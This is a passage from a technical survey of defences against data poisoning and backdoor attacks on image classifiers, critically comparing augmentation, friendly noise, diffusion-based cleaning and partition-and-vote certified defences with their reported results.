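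CutMix did much better against a visible backdoor patch on correctly labelled images. When every training image of one class carried the patch, CutMix reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 36% and raised accuracy from 85% to 94%. Most of that gain was accuracy the attack had removed, because the undefended network had learned to recognise the class by its patch and failed on images of the class without it. When a tenth of the class carried the patch, the success rate fell from 57% to 23% and accuracy rose by one percentage point. These figures are averages of only four runs.

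Borgnia and colleagues report no training times. Blending or pasting images takes very little computation compared with a pass through the network, and timings by Geiping and colleagues confirm this for CutMix. But MaxUp with four copies per image needs four forward passes and one backward pass, so training should take about twice as long as usual.

### Friendly noise

Augmentation disturbs poisons in a few coarse ways, while Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, disturb every pixel. They observe that an image can match the attacker's desired gradient only at particular points within its perturbation budget. At these points, the training loss is higher than for nearby images, and a small further change to the pixels breaks the match. Slightly changing every training image should therefore stop most poisons from working.

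Large random changes would also hurt accuracy, so the method, FrieNDs, first looks for changes that the network tolerates. For each image $x_i$ it computes

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\zeta}\; D_{KL}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2$$

where $f$ gives the network's predicted probabilities and $D_{KL}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. Minimising the first term keeps the prediction the same, and the second rewards larger noise. The limit $\zeta$ is 16/255 for each colour value. The resulting "friendly" noise concentrates in parts of the picture where the network is insensitive to changes.

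The defender trains for five passes with random noise only, computes the friendly noise once, and adds it to the images for the rest of training. Five passes are enough for the network to have a rough idea of the classes, but usually too few for the attack to have succeeded. The defender also adds fresh random noise of about the same size at every step. The results on CIFAR-10, with the random noise always taking one of two extreme values, were:

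| Attack | Setting | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, 8/255 | From scratch | 50% → 0% | 93.55% → 91.55% |
| Gradient matching, 16/255 | From scratch | 75% → 0% | 93.50% → 91.52% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 45% → 20% | 87.61% → 90.82% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 92% → 31% | 93.36% → 91.31% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer learning | 100% → 35% | 92.13% → 79.35% |
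| Feature Collision | Transfer learning | 100% → 30% | 92.12% → 79.07% |

The accuracy gain in the MetaPoison row comes from flips and crops, which were used to train only the defended network. In the other rows, the defence lowers accuracy by about two points in training from scratch and about 13 points in transfer learning. The second figure is much larger than the "slight" decrease that Liu and colleagues claim. Much of that drop probably occurs because the early layers stay frozen in transfer learning and so cannot adapt to noisy images.

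Friendly noise may protect less well in transfer learning because it is optimised to keep the network's output on each image the same, including on the poisons. When only the last layer is trained, a collision poison works because its features are close to the target's, and noise that preserves the output may leave those features close.

It is also unclear how much the friendly noise contributes. Liu and colleagues tested each component separately against gradient matching at 16/255. With friendly noise alone, and its limit doubled, 10% of attacks still succeeded. Uniform noise of up to 32/255 stopped all of them with 91.61% accuracy, slightly better than the full method's 91.52%. Other kinds of random noise lowered accuracy by about two points more, so friendly noise does improve on those. But a developer facing this attack could have skipped the optimisation and used uniform noise. The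 team ran this comparison only on gradient matching, and Geiping and colleagues found that in transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 90% of the time against random noise alone.

FrieNDs trains quickly, taking 37 minutes for 80 passes over the data. Adversarial training against poisons took four and a half hours in the same test. Both held attack success to 0%, and adversarial training reached 91.29% accuracy. Liu and colleagues do not give the time for ordinary training. Computing the friendly noise takes 20 optimisation steps per image, roughly equivalent to 20 more passes at most, so total training time should be no more than about 1.25 times that of ordinary training. Noise computed on a much smaller network protected the larger one equally well, which would reduce the time further.

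In a shorter training run, FrieNDs cut Sleeper Agent's success rate from 83% to 22%, with 89.8% accuracy. EPIC with 10% medoids performed nearly the same, with a 24% success rate and 89.6% accuracy. Strong augmentation kept accuracy at 91.3%, but the attack still succeeded 70% of the time.

Attackers already account for random flips and crops by averaging over a sample of them while making the poisons, and they can sample noise in the same way. They therefore don't have to try every noise pattern, although Liu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker's search would be hopeless because noise with two possible values per pixel has $2^p$ patterns for $p$ pixels.

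Liu and colleagues tried this with Sleeper Agent, and the attack's success rate against the defence rose from 22% to 31%. Adding friendly noise from earlier runs to the sample made no further difference. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because each rate lies within the other's margin of error, about nine percentage points either way. With 24 poisoned datasets, though, the test could easily have missed a real improvement. In their later diffusion study, Hong and colleagues describe stronger adaptive attacks on FrieNDs as promising future work.

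### What the developer has to control

None of the four methods requires the defender to have verified images or know how many images are poisoned, but all require some control over training. DP-SGD replaces the update rule, and adversarial training needs the network's gradients at every step. Augmentation and friendly noise change only the input images, so they are easier to add to someone else's training system.

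A developer who tunes a downloaded network controls only the final stage of training. Hong and colleagues applied DP-SGD to that stage alone, using the shopping records, and the success rate of one-poison attacks fell from 47% to 18%. When attackers used several poisons, 62% of attacks still succeeded. Applying DP-SGD only to the original training lowered the one-poison success rate to 17%. It did not lower the success rate of attacks with several poisons, although the attacker needed 3.5 poisons on average instead of 1.8.

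Geiping and colleagues had more success when they protected the base network. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time when the victim then retrained the last layer without the defence, compared with 10% when the defence stayed on throughout. An organisation that publishes trained networks could therefore pass some protection on to users who take no precautions.

Adversarial training and friendly noise both assume that the attacker's changes are small. Liu and colleagues argue that larger changes would be easy to detect, but this helps only if somebody or something checks the images. Neither method depends on poisons being rare, so the number of poisons matters less to them than to clipping or filtering. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker alter up to 5,000 images, which is every example of one CIFAR-10 class. Their defence still reduced the attack's success rate at 5,000,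 though by less than at 500.

The developer also has to choose the strength of the defence without seeing any attacks. In the last-layer test with Bullseye Polytope, putting a quarter of each batch in the poison group gave 91.2% accuracy and let 90% of attacks succeed. Putting three quarters there gave 88.6% accuracy and let 10% succeed. On real data, a developer can measure accuracy but not attack success, and choosing by accuracy alone would lead to the weaker defence.

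## Cleaning the images with a diffusion model

Random noise can stop a poison from working, but the network then has to learn from noisy images. In a 2024 study, Hong and colleagues add noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model before training starts. They revised the paper in 2025 and retitled it *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*.

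A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, removes the noise. It learns from ordinary pictures how to undo added noise, and it reconstructs a plausible dog from a noisy poisoned image. The attacker's perturbation is faint and precise, so strong noise obscures it, and the model has not learned to restore it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, had already used a ready-made diffusion model to clean test images, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against small changes to the input. Hong and colleagues clean the training data instead:

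1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$.
2. Add random noise from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of every training image.
3. Run the diffusion model once on each noisy image to estimate the original.
4. Train normally on the estimates, with the labels unchanged.

One run is enough because diffusion models already work with many noise levels. At step $t$ they mix an image $x$ with standard Gaussian noise $z$ as $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$, where $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ leaves the image plus noise of a known size, so the defender picks the step at which

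$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

and asks the model to predict the clean image from there. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 typically moves each value by about 26/255, more than the 16/255 that the attacker could use in most of the tests.

### From votes to a radius

The certificate requires many models, because it rests on how consistently they classify one fixed test image:

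1. Treat the whole training set as one long list of colour values.
2. Add noise, denoise, train a model and record its label for the test image. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
3. Find the label with the most votes.
4. Train a second batch of models and count how many of them choose that label. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability that a new model would choose it.
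5. If $p$ is above one half, the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% gives 0, 84% gives 1 and 97.7% gives 2.

The formula comes from randomized smoothing, a technique for certifying predictions against altered test images. The noisy copies of a training set form a cloud centred on that set, and an attacker who alters the images moves the centre. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the copies that produce the label "fish" from those that produce "dog", and that a share $p$ of the cloud lies on the fish side. The centre is then $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the boundary. If the attacker moves the centre by less than that distance, more than half of the cloud stays on the fish side, and "fish" remains the majority label. The real boundary may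 have any shape, but the smoothing theorem shows that the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the centre.

The original theorem concerned a fixed classifier with noise added to its input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) extended it to arbitrary functions, so the noisy input can be a training set and the function can include all of training. The denoiser is part of that function too. A better denoiser makes the models agree more often, which raises $p$, but the proof holds even for a poor one. The proof does require that the training data influence the model only after the noise has been added.

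In the fish photograph example, suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and 940 of the 1,000 models in the second batch answer "fish". With 99% confidence, the true probability of that answer is at least 0.92. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.92)$ is about 1.41, the radius is 0.25 × 1.41 = 0.35. If only 600 models had answered "fish", the bound would be about 0.56 and the radius only 0.04. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of just 0.65, because with 1,000 votes the lower bound on the probability is still below 1.

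The defender calculates this radius around the training set they have, including the poisons. If the unaltered images lie within 0.35 of that set, a vote among models trained on noised and denoised copies of those images would also have produced "fish". The certificate therefore guarantees that poisoning within this radius did not change the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

### How small the certified changes are

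The radius limits the total change across the dataset. According to the 2025 abstract, the guarantee holds only for the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Most attacks have a perturbation budget in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the change to each colour value separately. To compare the two, Hong and colleagues assume that the attacker changes all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget. A budget of 8/255 then becomes 1.74 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and 16/255 becomes 3.48.

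These figures are for one image. If $\sigma$ uses the same colour scale, the change to a single poison at 8/255 can therefore be about five times the example's radius of 0.35. Hong and colleagues measure an attack by summing over all the altered images, which gives 870 for 500 poisons. The smoothing proof would also support a more generous measure, the $\ell_2$ distance between the two whole datasets, but that is still 39, over 100 times the radius. An attacker who stayed inside the radius could change each colour value by only 1.6/255 when altering one image, and could not change every value by even one level when altering 500.

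So the certificate doesn't cover the standard attacks, and whatever protection the defence gives against them has to be measured. Hong and colleagues acknowledge an extremely large gap between what they can certify and what attacks achieve. When defenders denoise test images, practical attacks come close to the certified limit: if the proof guarantees 50% accuracy, a real attacker might push accuracy down to 55%. In poisoning, attacks fail even at sizes where the proof guarantees nothing. Either the known attacks are far from the best possible ones or a tighter proof exists, and the experiments can't tell which. (Other certificates limit the number of altered images and allow any change to each.)

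Backdoors fall outside the guarantee for a different reason, although Hong and colleagues did test them. The proof compares two training sets on the same test image, but a backdoor attacker also changes the test image by adding a trigger. The proof does not limit how much the models' votes may differ between the image with the trigger and the image without it.

### Accuracy and attack success as the noise grows

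Most of the 2024 experiments used CIFAR-10, up to 500 poisons and a budget of 16/255, because attacks at 8/255 often failed without any defence. The team also rewrote several attacks to obey an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.5 to 6.5 per image. Each used a single denoised dataset, so none of the results below depends on the certificate. The table shows attack success for white-box attackers, with clean accuracy in brackets:

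| $\sigma$ | Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning, $\ell_\infty$ | Gradient matching, from scratch, $\ell_\infty$ | Gradient matching, from scratch, $\ell_2$ | Sleeper Agent, from scratch, $\ell_\infty$ | Sleeper Agent, from scratch, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 100% (93.5%) | 65% (92.3%) | 71% (92.2%) | 35% (92.4%) | 40.5% (92.4%) |
| 0.1 | 0% (93.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 54% (86.4%) | 17% (86.1%) | 66.5% (84.4%) |
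| 0.25 | 0% (92.7%) | 3% (71.9%) | 10% (72.3%) | 8% (73.0%) | 19.5% (71.8%) |
| 0.5 | 1% (90.8%) | 9% (46.0%) | 11% (46.7%) | 9.5% (47.0%) | 13% (46.8%) |

In transfer learning, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 is nearly sufficient as a defence. It cut the success rate of Feature Collision from 69% to 0% and that of Convex Polytope from 12% to 0%, and it left Bullseye Polytope at 4% under the $\ell_2$ limit. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so the abstract's claim of a negligible drop is true in this setting.

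When a network is trained from scratch, however, the same noise level lowers accuracy by about six points, and a $\sigma$ of 0.25 lowers it by about 20. The likely reason is that denoising removes fine detail, and a network trained only on denoised images must then classify sharp test images. In transfer learning, the network has already learned from unaltered images.

The worst result is Sleeper Agent under the $\ell_2$ limit. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the defence raised the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 66.5% and lowered accuracy by eight points. With 100 attacks per setting, a rise of 26 points is too large to be chance. In the black-box version the rate rose from 39.5% to 44.5%, which could be chance but is certainly no improvement. Gradient matching under the $\ell_2$ limit also kept most of its strength. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit can make large changes to a few colour values,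 and light noise may not remove them. That would explain why the defence fails, but not why it helps the attacker. A developer who chose 0.1 to preserve accuracy, without knowing how the attacker had distributed the changes, could end up worse off than with no defence.

The attack success rates stop falling once $\sigma$ reaches 0.5, and many of the remaining successes are probably ordinary errors. A model with 46% accuracy is wrong 54% of the time, so if its errors were spread evenly over the nine other classes, it would give a target the attacker's label 6% of the time without any attack.

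Results were less uniform on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the team fine-tuned networks with 250 poisons. A $\sigma$ of 0.1 cut Feature Collision's success rate from 79% to 3% and Convex Polytope's from 95% to 15%, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time. Stopping most Bullseye Polytope attacks took a $\sigma$ of 0.25. In the black-box test, Bullseye Polytope's success rate rose from 9% to 33.3% at a $\sigma$ of 0.1. The 33.3% deserves little weight because it cannot come from exactly 100 attempts and probably comes from far fewer.

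Hong and colleagues also repeated Schwarzschild and colleagues' transfer-learning benchmark, which has a smaller budget. They started at a $\sigma$ of 0.5, which cut the success rate of white-box Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 10% but lowered accuracy from 69% to 56%. They did not try 0.1 on this benchmark, so it is unknown whether a milder setting would have been enough.

None of these attackers designed poisons to survive denoising. An attacker who knew about the defence could run candidate poisons through a similar diffusion model while making them, averaging over many draws of noise. Hong and colleagues describe current attacks as weak and ask that future attacks use their defence as a baseline.

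### Ten thousand models or one

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models to draw their certified accuracy curves. With a fast training method, each model took 15 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a total of 1.7 GPU-days. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest.

The 1.7-day figure is favourable. Training 10,000 models at 15 seconds each already takes that long, so the figure seems to leave out denoising, and every model that gets fresh noise needs its own denoised copy of the 50,000 images. In the attack experiments, training one model took about 30 minutes. At that speed, 10,000 models would take about 208 GPU-days. The same models can certify any number of test images, but the certificate applies to their vote, so a developer who wants certified predictions also has to run all the models on every input.

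For practical use, Hong and colleagues recommend making one denoised copy of the training images and training on it as usual. This adds one pass of a diffusion model over the images before training and no work at prediction time. They don't report how long the pass takes. Training on one copy produces a single model rather than a vote, so the developer gives up the certificate. This is a small loss because the certificate covers so little at realistic attack sizes.

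Because the cleaning is separate from the training, a developer can also use the cleaned images with any training system, including one they cannot modify.

### Warm starts

The same separation lets a developer choose the network's starting weights. Hong and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy this way, and they call the method warm starting. In the first version, the network trains for 10 passes on the original, possibly poisoned images and then for 30 on the denoised ones. In the second, it starts from weights that somebody else trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large public image collection, and trains for 40 passes on the denoised images.

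| $\sigma$ | Gradient matching, ordinary start | Ten passes on the suspect images first | ImageNet-21k weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 65% (92.3%) | 65% (92.3%) | 14% (86.6%) |
| 0.1 | 9% (86.5%) | 9% (86.5%) | 4% (84.1%) |
| 0.25 | 3% (71.9%) | 5% (72.7%) | 0% (79.0%) |
| 0.5 | 9% (46.0%) | 7% (47.2%) | 5% (67.7%) |
| 1.0 | 7% (41.3%) | 8% (38.6%) | 6% (54.0%) |

The cells again show attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets. Starting training on the suspect images hardly improves accuracy. Hong and colleagues report gains of 0.5 to 2.2 points when $\sigma$ is above 0.1, but the largest gain in their table is 1.2 points, and accuracy falls by almost three points when $\sigma$ is 1.0.

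The ImageNet weights raise accuracy by 7 points at a noise level of 0.25 and by 22 at 0.5, but lower it by 2.4 points at 0.1, where a developer would prefer to work. They also cut the attack's success from 65% to 14% with no denoising, so some of the protection in that column comes from the starting weights. Accuracy did not improve against the other two attacks the team tried. It stayed about the same or fell slightly against Sleeper Agent, and it fell from 93.3% to 71.1% in the Bullseye Polytope test at 0.1, presumably because the ImageNet weights replaced a network that had already learned CIFAR-10.

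The guarantee holds with a warm start from ImageNet weights, provided that the attacker had no influence on them. Hong and colleagues state that it holds with either kind of warm start, because it does not depend on how a model trains, but this does not follow for the first version. There, the network trains on the suspect images before noise is added, so the attacker's exact changes can affect the starting weights, and the argument about a shifted cloud no longer applies. Since that version gains so little accuracy, a developer who wants the certificate should leave it out.

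### Where a clean diffusion model comes from

The method assumes that a suitable diffusion model exists and that the attacker has not influenced it. Researchers have published several for CIFAR-10, but these are usually trained on the CIFAR-10 training images, so this one may have been trained on clean originals of the pictures it was cleaning. A developer with new photographs of everyday objects might find a model trained on similar images, but a developer with medical scans probably would not. A model trained only on photographs may remove details that matter in a scan.

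In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) object to how much clean data earlier purification methods need. One method trained its diffusion model on the complete clean training set, and another needed 20% of that set to fine-tune a model that had already learned from clean data. A defender who has the clean training set could train on it directly.

ECLIPSE defends against indiscriminate attacks in which the attacker alters every training image. Filtering can't help here, because a perfect filter would delete the entire dataset, so the defender has to repair the images. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has a small private set of clean images from the same source, less than 5% as large as the training set (up to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10).

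The clean images are very little data for training a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues first tried to enlarge the set with crops, flips, rotations and mixup, but the resulting models failed against some attacks. They attribute this to augmentation distorting the distribution that the diffusion model learns to reproduce. Instead, they copy the clean images many times, train a diffusion model from scratch on the copies, add noise to the poisoned images, and use the model to clean them.

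They support the noising step with a theorem. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of poisoned and clean images after noising up to time $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0$$

so adding noise never makes the two easier to tell apart. The theorem gives no rate, however, and the same noise also destroys the content of the pictures. The rate turned out to depend on the poison. Noise quickly swamped fine-grained perturbations, but smooth ones that spread over large areas survived much longer, and enough noise to remove those would ruin the images. ECLIPSE therefore adds a moderate amount, denoises, and then converts some images to greyscale at random and adds a little more noise to weaken what is left.

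Wang and colleagues report that ECLIPSE has an advantage of 38.4% in test accuracy over earlier defences on CIFAR-10, and an advantage of 4.41% when the data is unpoisoned. They also designed an adaptive attack against ECLIPSE and found that it still worked as a defence. These results concern overall accuracy, so they are not evidence that ECLIPSE would stop a targeted attack.

PureGen, also from 2024, needs no verified images. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the defender trains a generative model on the poisoned dataset itself, assuming that a model trained on 99% clean images will mostly learn what clean images look like. The defender then changes each image in hundreds of small random steps towards images that are likely under the model, until the perturbation is gone. The generative model can be a diffusion model or an energy-based model. An energy-based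 model gives likely images low scores, so the steps move each image towards a lower score. PureGen has no certificate, and the smoothing proof could not supply one, because the cleaning model has learned from the attacker's images before any noise is added.

PureVQ-GAN, by several members of the same team, replaces the hundreds of steps with one. It compresses each image to an 8 × 8 grid, replaces each cell with the nearest of 512 learned patterns, and rebuilds the picture from these. A second network, which learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, keeps the results sharp. The team tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, and added plain JPEG compression as a comparison:

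| Cleaning method | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% (94.8%) | 44% (94.9%) | 46% (89.8%) |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% (90.9%) | 1.6% (91.0%) | 0% (91.5%) |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% (93.0%) | 1.4% (92.9%) | 0% (87.5%) |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% (92.8%) | 1.6% (94.6%) | 0% (91.4%) |
| JPEG | 0% (90.0%) | 1.8% (92.9%) | 0% (90.4%) |

Branch and colleagues say that PureVQ-GAN is over 50 times faster than the iterative methods, but that comparison counts only cleaning time. The defender first has to train the cleaning model for 100 passes, and the version in the table has 300 million parameters, about 27 times as many as the classifier it protects. Their claim that the rebuilt images are nearly lossless is hard to believe, because 64 cells with 512 options each hold only 576 bits, against 24,576 in the original image.

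The JPEG row makes the generative models harder to justify. JPEG compression needs no training, no clean data and almost no computing, yet it stopped these attacks about as well as the generative models did, with accuracy within about three points of theirs in either direction. It discards fine detail, so it may have worked because these attacks hide their changes there. Wang and colleagues note that JPEG compression is effective mainly against fine-grained poisons, and Zeng and colleagues have shown with Narcissus that an attacker can restrict a trigger to coarse patterns.

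## Splitting the data and voting

Cleaning an image works only if the attacker's changes are faint or fine enough to remove. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, let the attacker change an image in any way and limit only the number of images. Their method, DPA, trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote:

1. Compute a number from each training example by a fixed rule, called a hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
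2. Divide that number by $k$, the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the example's part.
3. Train one model on each part.
4. Run all $k$ models on the test image and return the label with the most votes. In a tie, return the label that comes first in a fixed numbering of the classes.

The part an example is assigned to must depend on that example alone. If it depended on the example's place in a list, an attacker could insert one image at the top, shift all the others into new parts and affect every model. Training must also be repeatable, so that a part without poison always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each part and fix the random seed.

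### How many votes an attacker must change

Adding or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. The worst case for the defender is a vote that moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the answer therefore stays the same after any

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

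additions and removals. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ comes before $c$ in the numbering and 0 otherwise. It accounts for the tie rule, because a rival that wins ties needs one vote fewer.

Suppose 250 models classify the fish photograph, and 150 vote "fish", 60 vote "dog" and 40 vote for other classes. "Fish" leads "dog" by 90 votes, so switching 45 votes from "fish" to "dog" would tie them at 105. The class that comes first in the numbering wins a tie, so the prediction tolerates 45 changed votes if "fish" comes first and 44 if "dog" does.

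Levine and Feizi count an altered image as two changes, the removal of the original and the insertion of the new version. The two versions usually have different pixel sums and fall into different parts, so one altered image can affect two models. A tolerance of 45 changes therefore covers 45 inserted images but only 22 altered ones.

The standard benchmark alters 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes because each alteration is a removal and an insertion. A vote among $k$ models can certify a prediction against at most $k/2$ changes, which is 125 for 250 models. The 500 insertions alone would be enough to put two poisons in each of the 250 parts, and an attacker who knows the hash can steer a poison into a chosen part by adjusting a few pixel values. Certifying a prediction against 1,000 changes would take at least 2,000 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 25 CIFAR-10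 images.

An attack that uses more poisoned examples than the guarantee covers may still fail. The proof assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote, and real ones are rarely that powerful.

If the attacker can alter images on a fixed list but cannot add or remove any, a developer could avoid the double counting by assigning images to parts by their position on the list. An altered image would then stay in its original part and count once. For 500 altered images, this would halve the minimum number of models to 1,000, with 50 images each. Levine and Feizi do something similar for attackers who change only labels, by sorting the images and ignoring the labels.

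### Why small parts make weak models

More parts raise the ceiling on the guarantee but leave each model with less to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured both effects, using as a summary the number of changes at which half of the test images were still correctly classified with a guarantee:

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of test images |
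|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy because models that are right all choose the same class, while the errors are spread over several. CIFAR-10 accuracy is still 70.2% or less, compared with 92% to 95% for most of the undefended networks in earlier sections. The older network design that Levine and Feizi used may account for part of the difference. With the data split into 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack.

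Digits are so much easier to classify that a model trained on fifty images recognises most of them. With 1,200 such models, the majority can be large enough that hundreds of changes to the training data don't alter the result of the vote.

Levine and Feizi also offer a version that reaches 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts. It splits only the labels, and every model learns features from the full set of images. Its guarantee holds only if the images are trustworthy, so it does not cover clean-label attacks, which alter the images.

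Training takes little computation because the data is divided among the models. On the reported times, training all 250 CIFAR-10 models takes about 2.4 hours on one graphics processor. Prediction takes more computation than with a single model, since every test image has to pass through all 250. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced this computation by using narrower networks. Computation grows roughly with the square of a network's width, so $k$ models with their width divided by $\sqrt{k}$ should together need about as much as one full-width model. On 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures, 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide one. Classifying 50,000 images took the 16 models 78 seconds and the single model 14, partly because the last layer, which has 1,000 classes, shrinks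 less than the others. But 16 models can tolerate at most eight changes, or four altered images, among the 1.28 million.

### Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election

DPA's proof assumes that the attacker can aim each poison at a model that votes for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this harder by letting models share data. It cuts the training set into $kd$ small pieces and gives each piece to $d$ of $kd$ models. With $k = 250$ and $d = 16$, there are 4,000 models, each trained on about 200 images as before. One poison reaches 16 of the 4,000 models, the same share as one out of 250, but those 16 are a fixed group whose members vote in different ways.

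If the fish vote keeps its proportions, 2,400 models vote "fish" and 960 vote "dog", a gap of 1,440. Each "fish" voter that switches to "dog" narrows the gap by two, so one poison that reaches a group of 16 "fish" voters could narrow it by 32, which gives the old tolerance of 45. An average group has 9.6 "fish" voters, 3.8 "dog" voters, who can't narrow the gap further, and 2.6 other voters, who can narrow it by one each. One poison could therefore narrow the gap by about 21.8, and if every group were average, the tolerance would be 66. The actual certificate uses each group's votes and assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging groups, so it lies between 45 and 66.

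*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the 40 models that voted for neither "fish" nor "dog". Its method, ROE, holds a second round between the top two classes, in which each model votes for the one it scored higher. If 30 of the 40 choose "fish", the result is 180 to 70, and about 55 votes would have to change to overturn it directly. If the 40 split evenly, the gap stays at 90, so the second round doesn't help.

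A run-off also lets the attacker push "fish" out of the top two, or replace "dog" with a third class that would do better against "fish". The certificate is the smallest number of changes that any of these attacks could require, so the extra votes do not always help.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method is guaranteed to classify correctly. The boosted version of DPA trains 16 copies of each model from different random seeds and averages their scores.

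| Method | Models ($k=50$) | 10 changes | 20 changes | Models ($k=250$) | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| DPA with ROE | 50 | 49.1% | 21.3% | 250 | 46.1% | 37.9% | 17.5% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 48.9% | 19.9% | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |
| Finite Aggregation with ROE | 800 | 51.2% | 22.1% | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 20.5% |
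| Boosted DPA with ROE | 800 | 52.7% | 27.5% | 4,000 | 46.9% | 39.5% | 19.8% |

ROE improves DPA more efficiently than Finite Aggregation does. It needs no extra models, and in most columns it improves DPA more than Finite Aggregation does with 16 times as many models. With $k = 250$, training took about 3 hours for DPA with ROE and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation. Finite Aggregation leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged (70.6%, compared with 70.2% for DPA, with $k = 50$). ROE lowers it slightly, according to Rezaei and colleagues, because models that are unreliable on an image now affect its label.

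Their largest reported gain, about 27 points over Finite Aggregation, deserves caution. It comes from a CIFAR-10 run at $k = 50$, where boosting with 32 copies certified 47.6% of test images against 20 changes, compared with 27.5% for 16 copies. On traffic signs, going from 16 to 32 copies raised the certified share only from 58.0% to 58.4%, so something other than the number of copies probably differed in the CIFAR-10 run.

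Even in the best case at 50 changes, the guarantee holds for only one test image in five when 25 training images, or 0.05% of the training set, are altered.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) introduces EnsembleCert, which does not assume that one change is enough to control a model. It calculates how well each model withstands flipped labels and uses the results to tighten the guarantee for the vote. When the individual models were robust, splitting the data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones, which would reduce the loss of accuracy. But the method covers only flipped labels, and its exact calculation applies only to sufficiently wide networks. Using it against clean-label poisoning would require a similar calculation for altered images.

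### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better vote counting helps only up to a point if the models need many examples to learn the task. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most data-efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a given input accurately, then no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisons, up to a constant factor. Intuitively, once poisons are that common, a sample of $n$ examples can be expected to contain at least one.

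DPA would be close to this limit. A developer can divide $N$ examples into $N/n$ parts, each just large enough to train an accurate model. If the winning class leads by a fixed share of the votes, the tolerance is a fixed share of $N/n$. For CIFAR-10 and a method that needs 200 images, $N/n$ is 250.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only for three simplified problems. In the first, the inputs fall into perfect clusters and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. In the second, labels follow no pattern and the learner has to memorise each one. In the third, each class is a round cloud of normally distributed points. Because the conjecture leaves a constant unspecified, a defence several times stronger than DPA would still be consistent with it.

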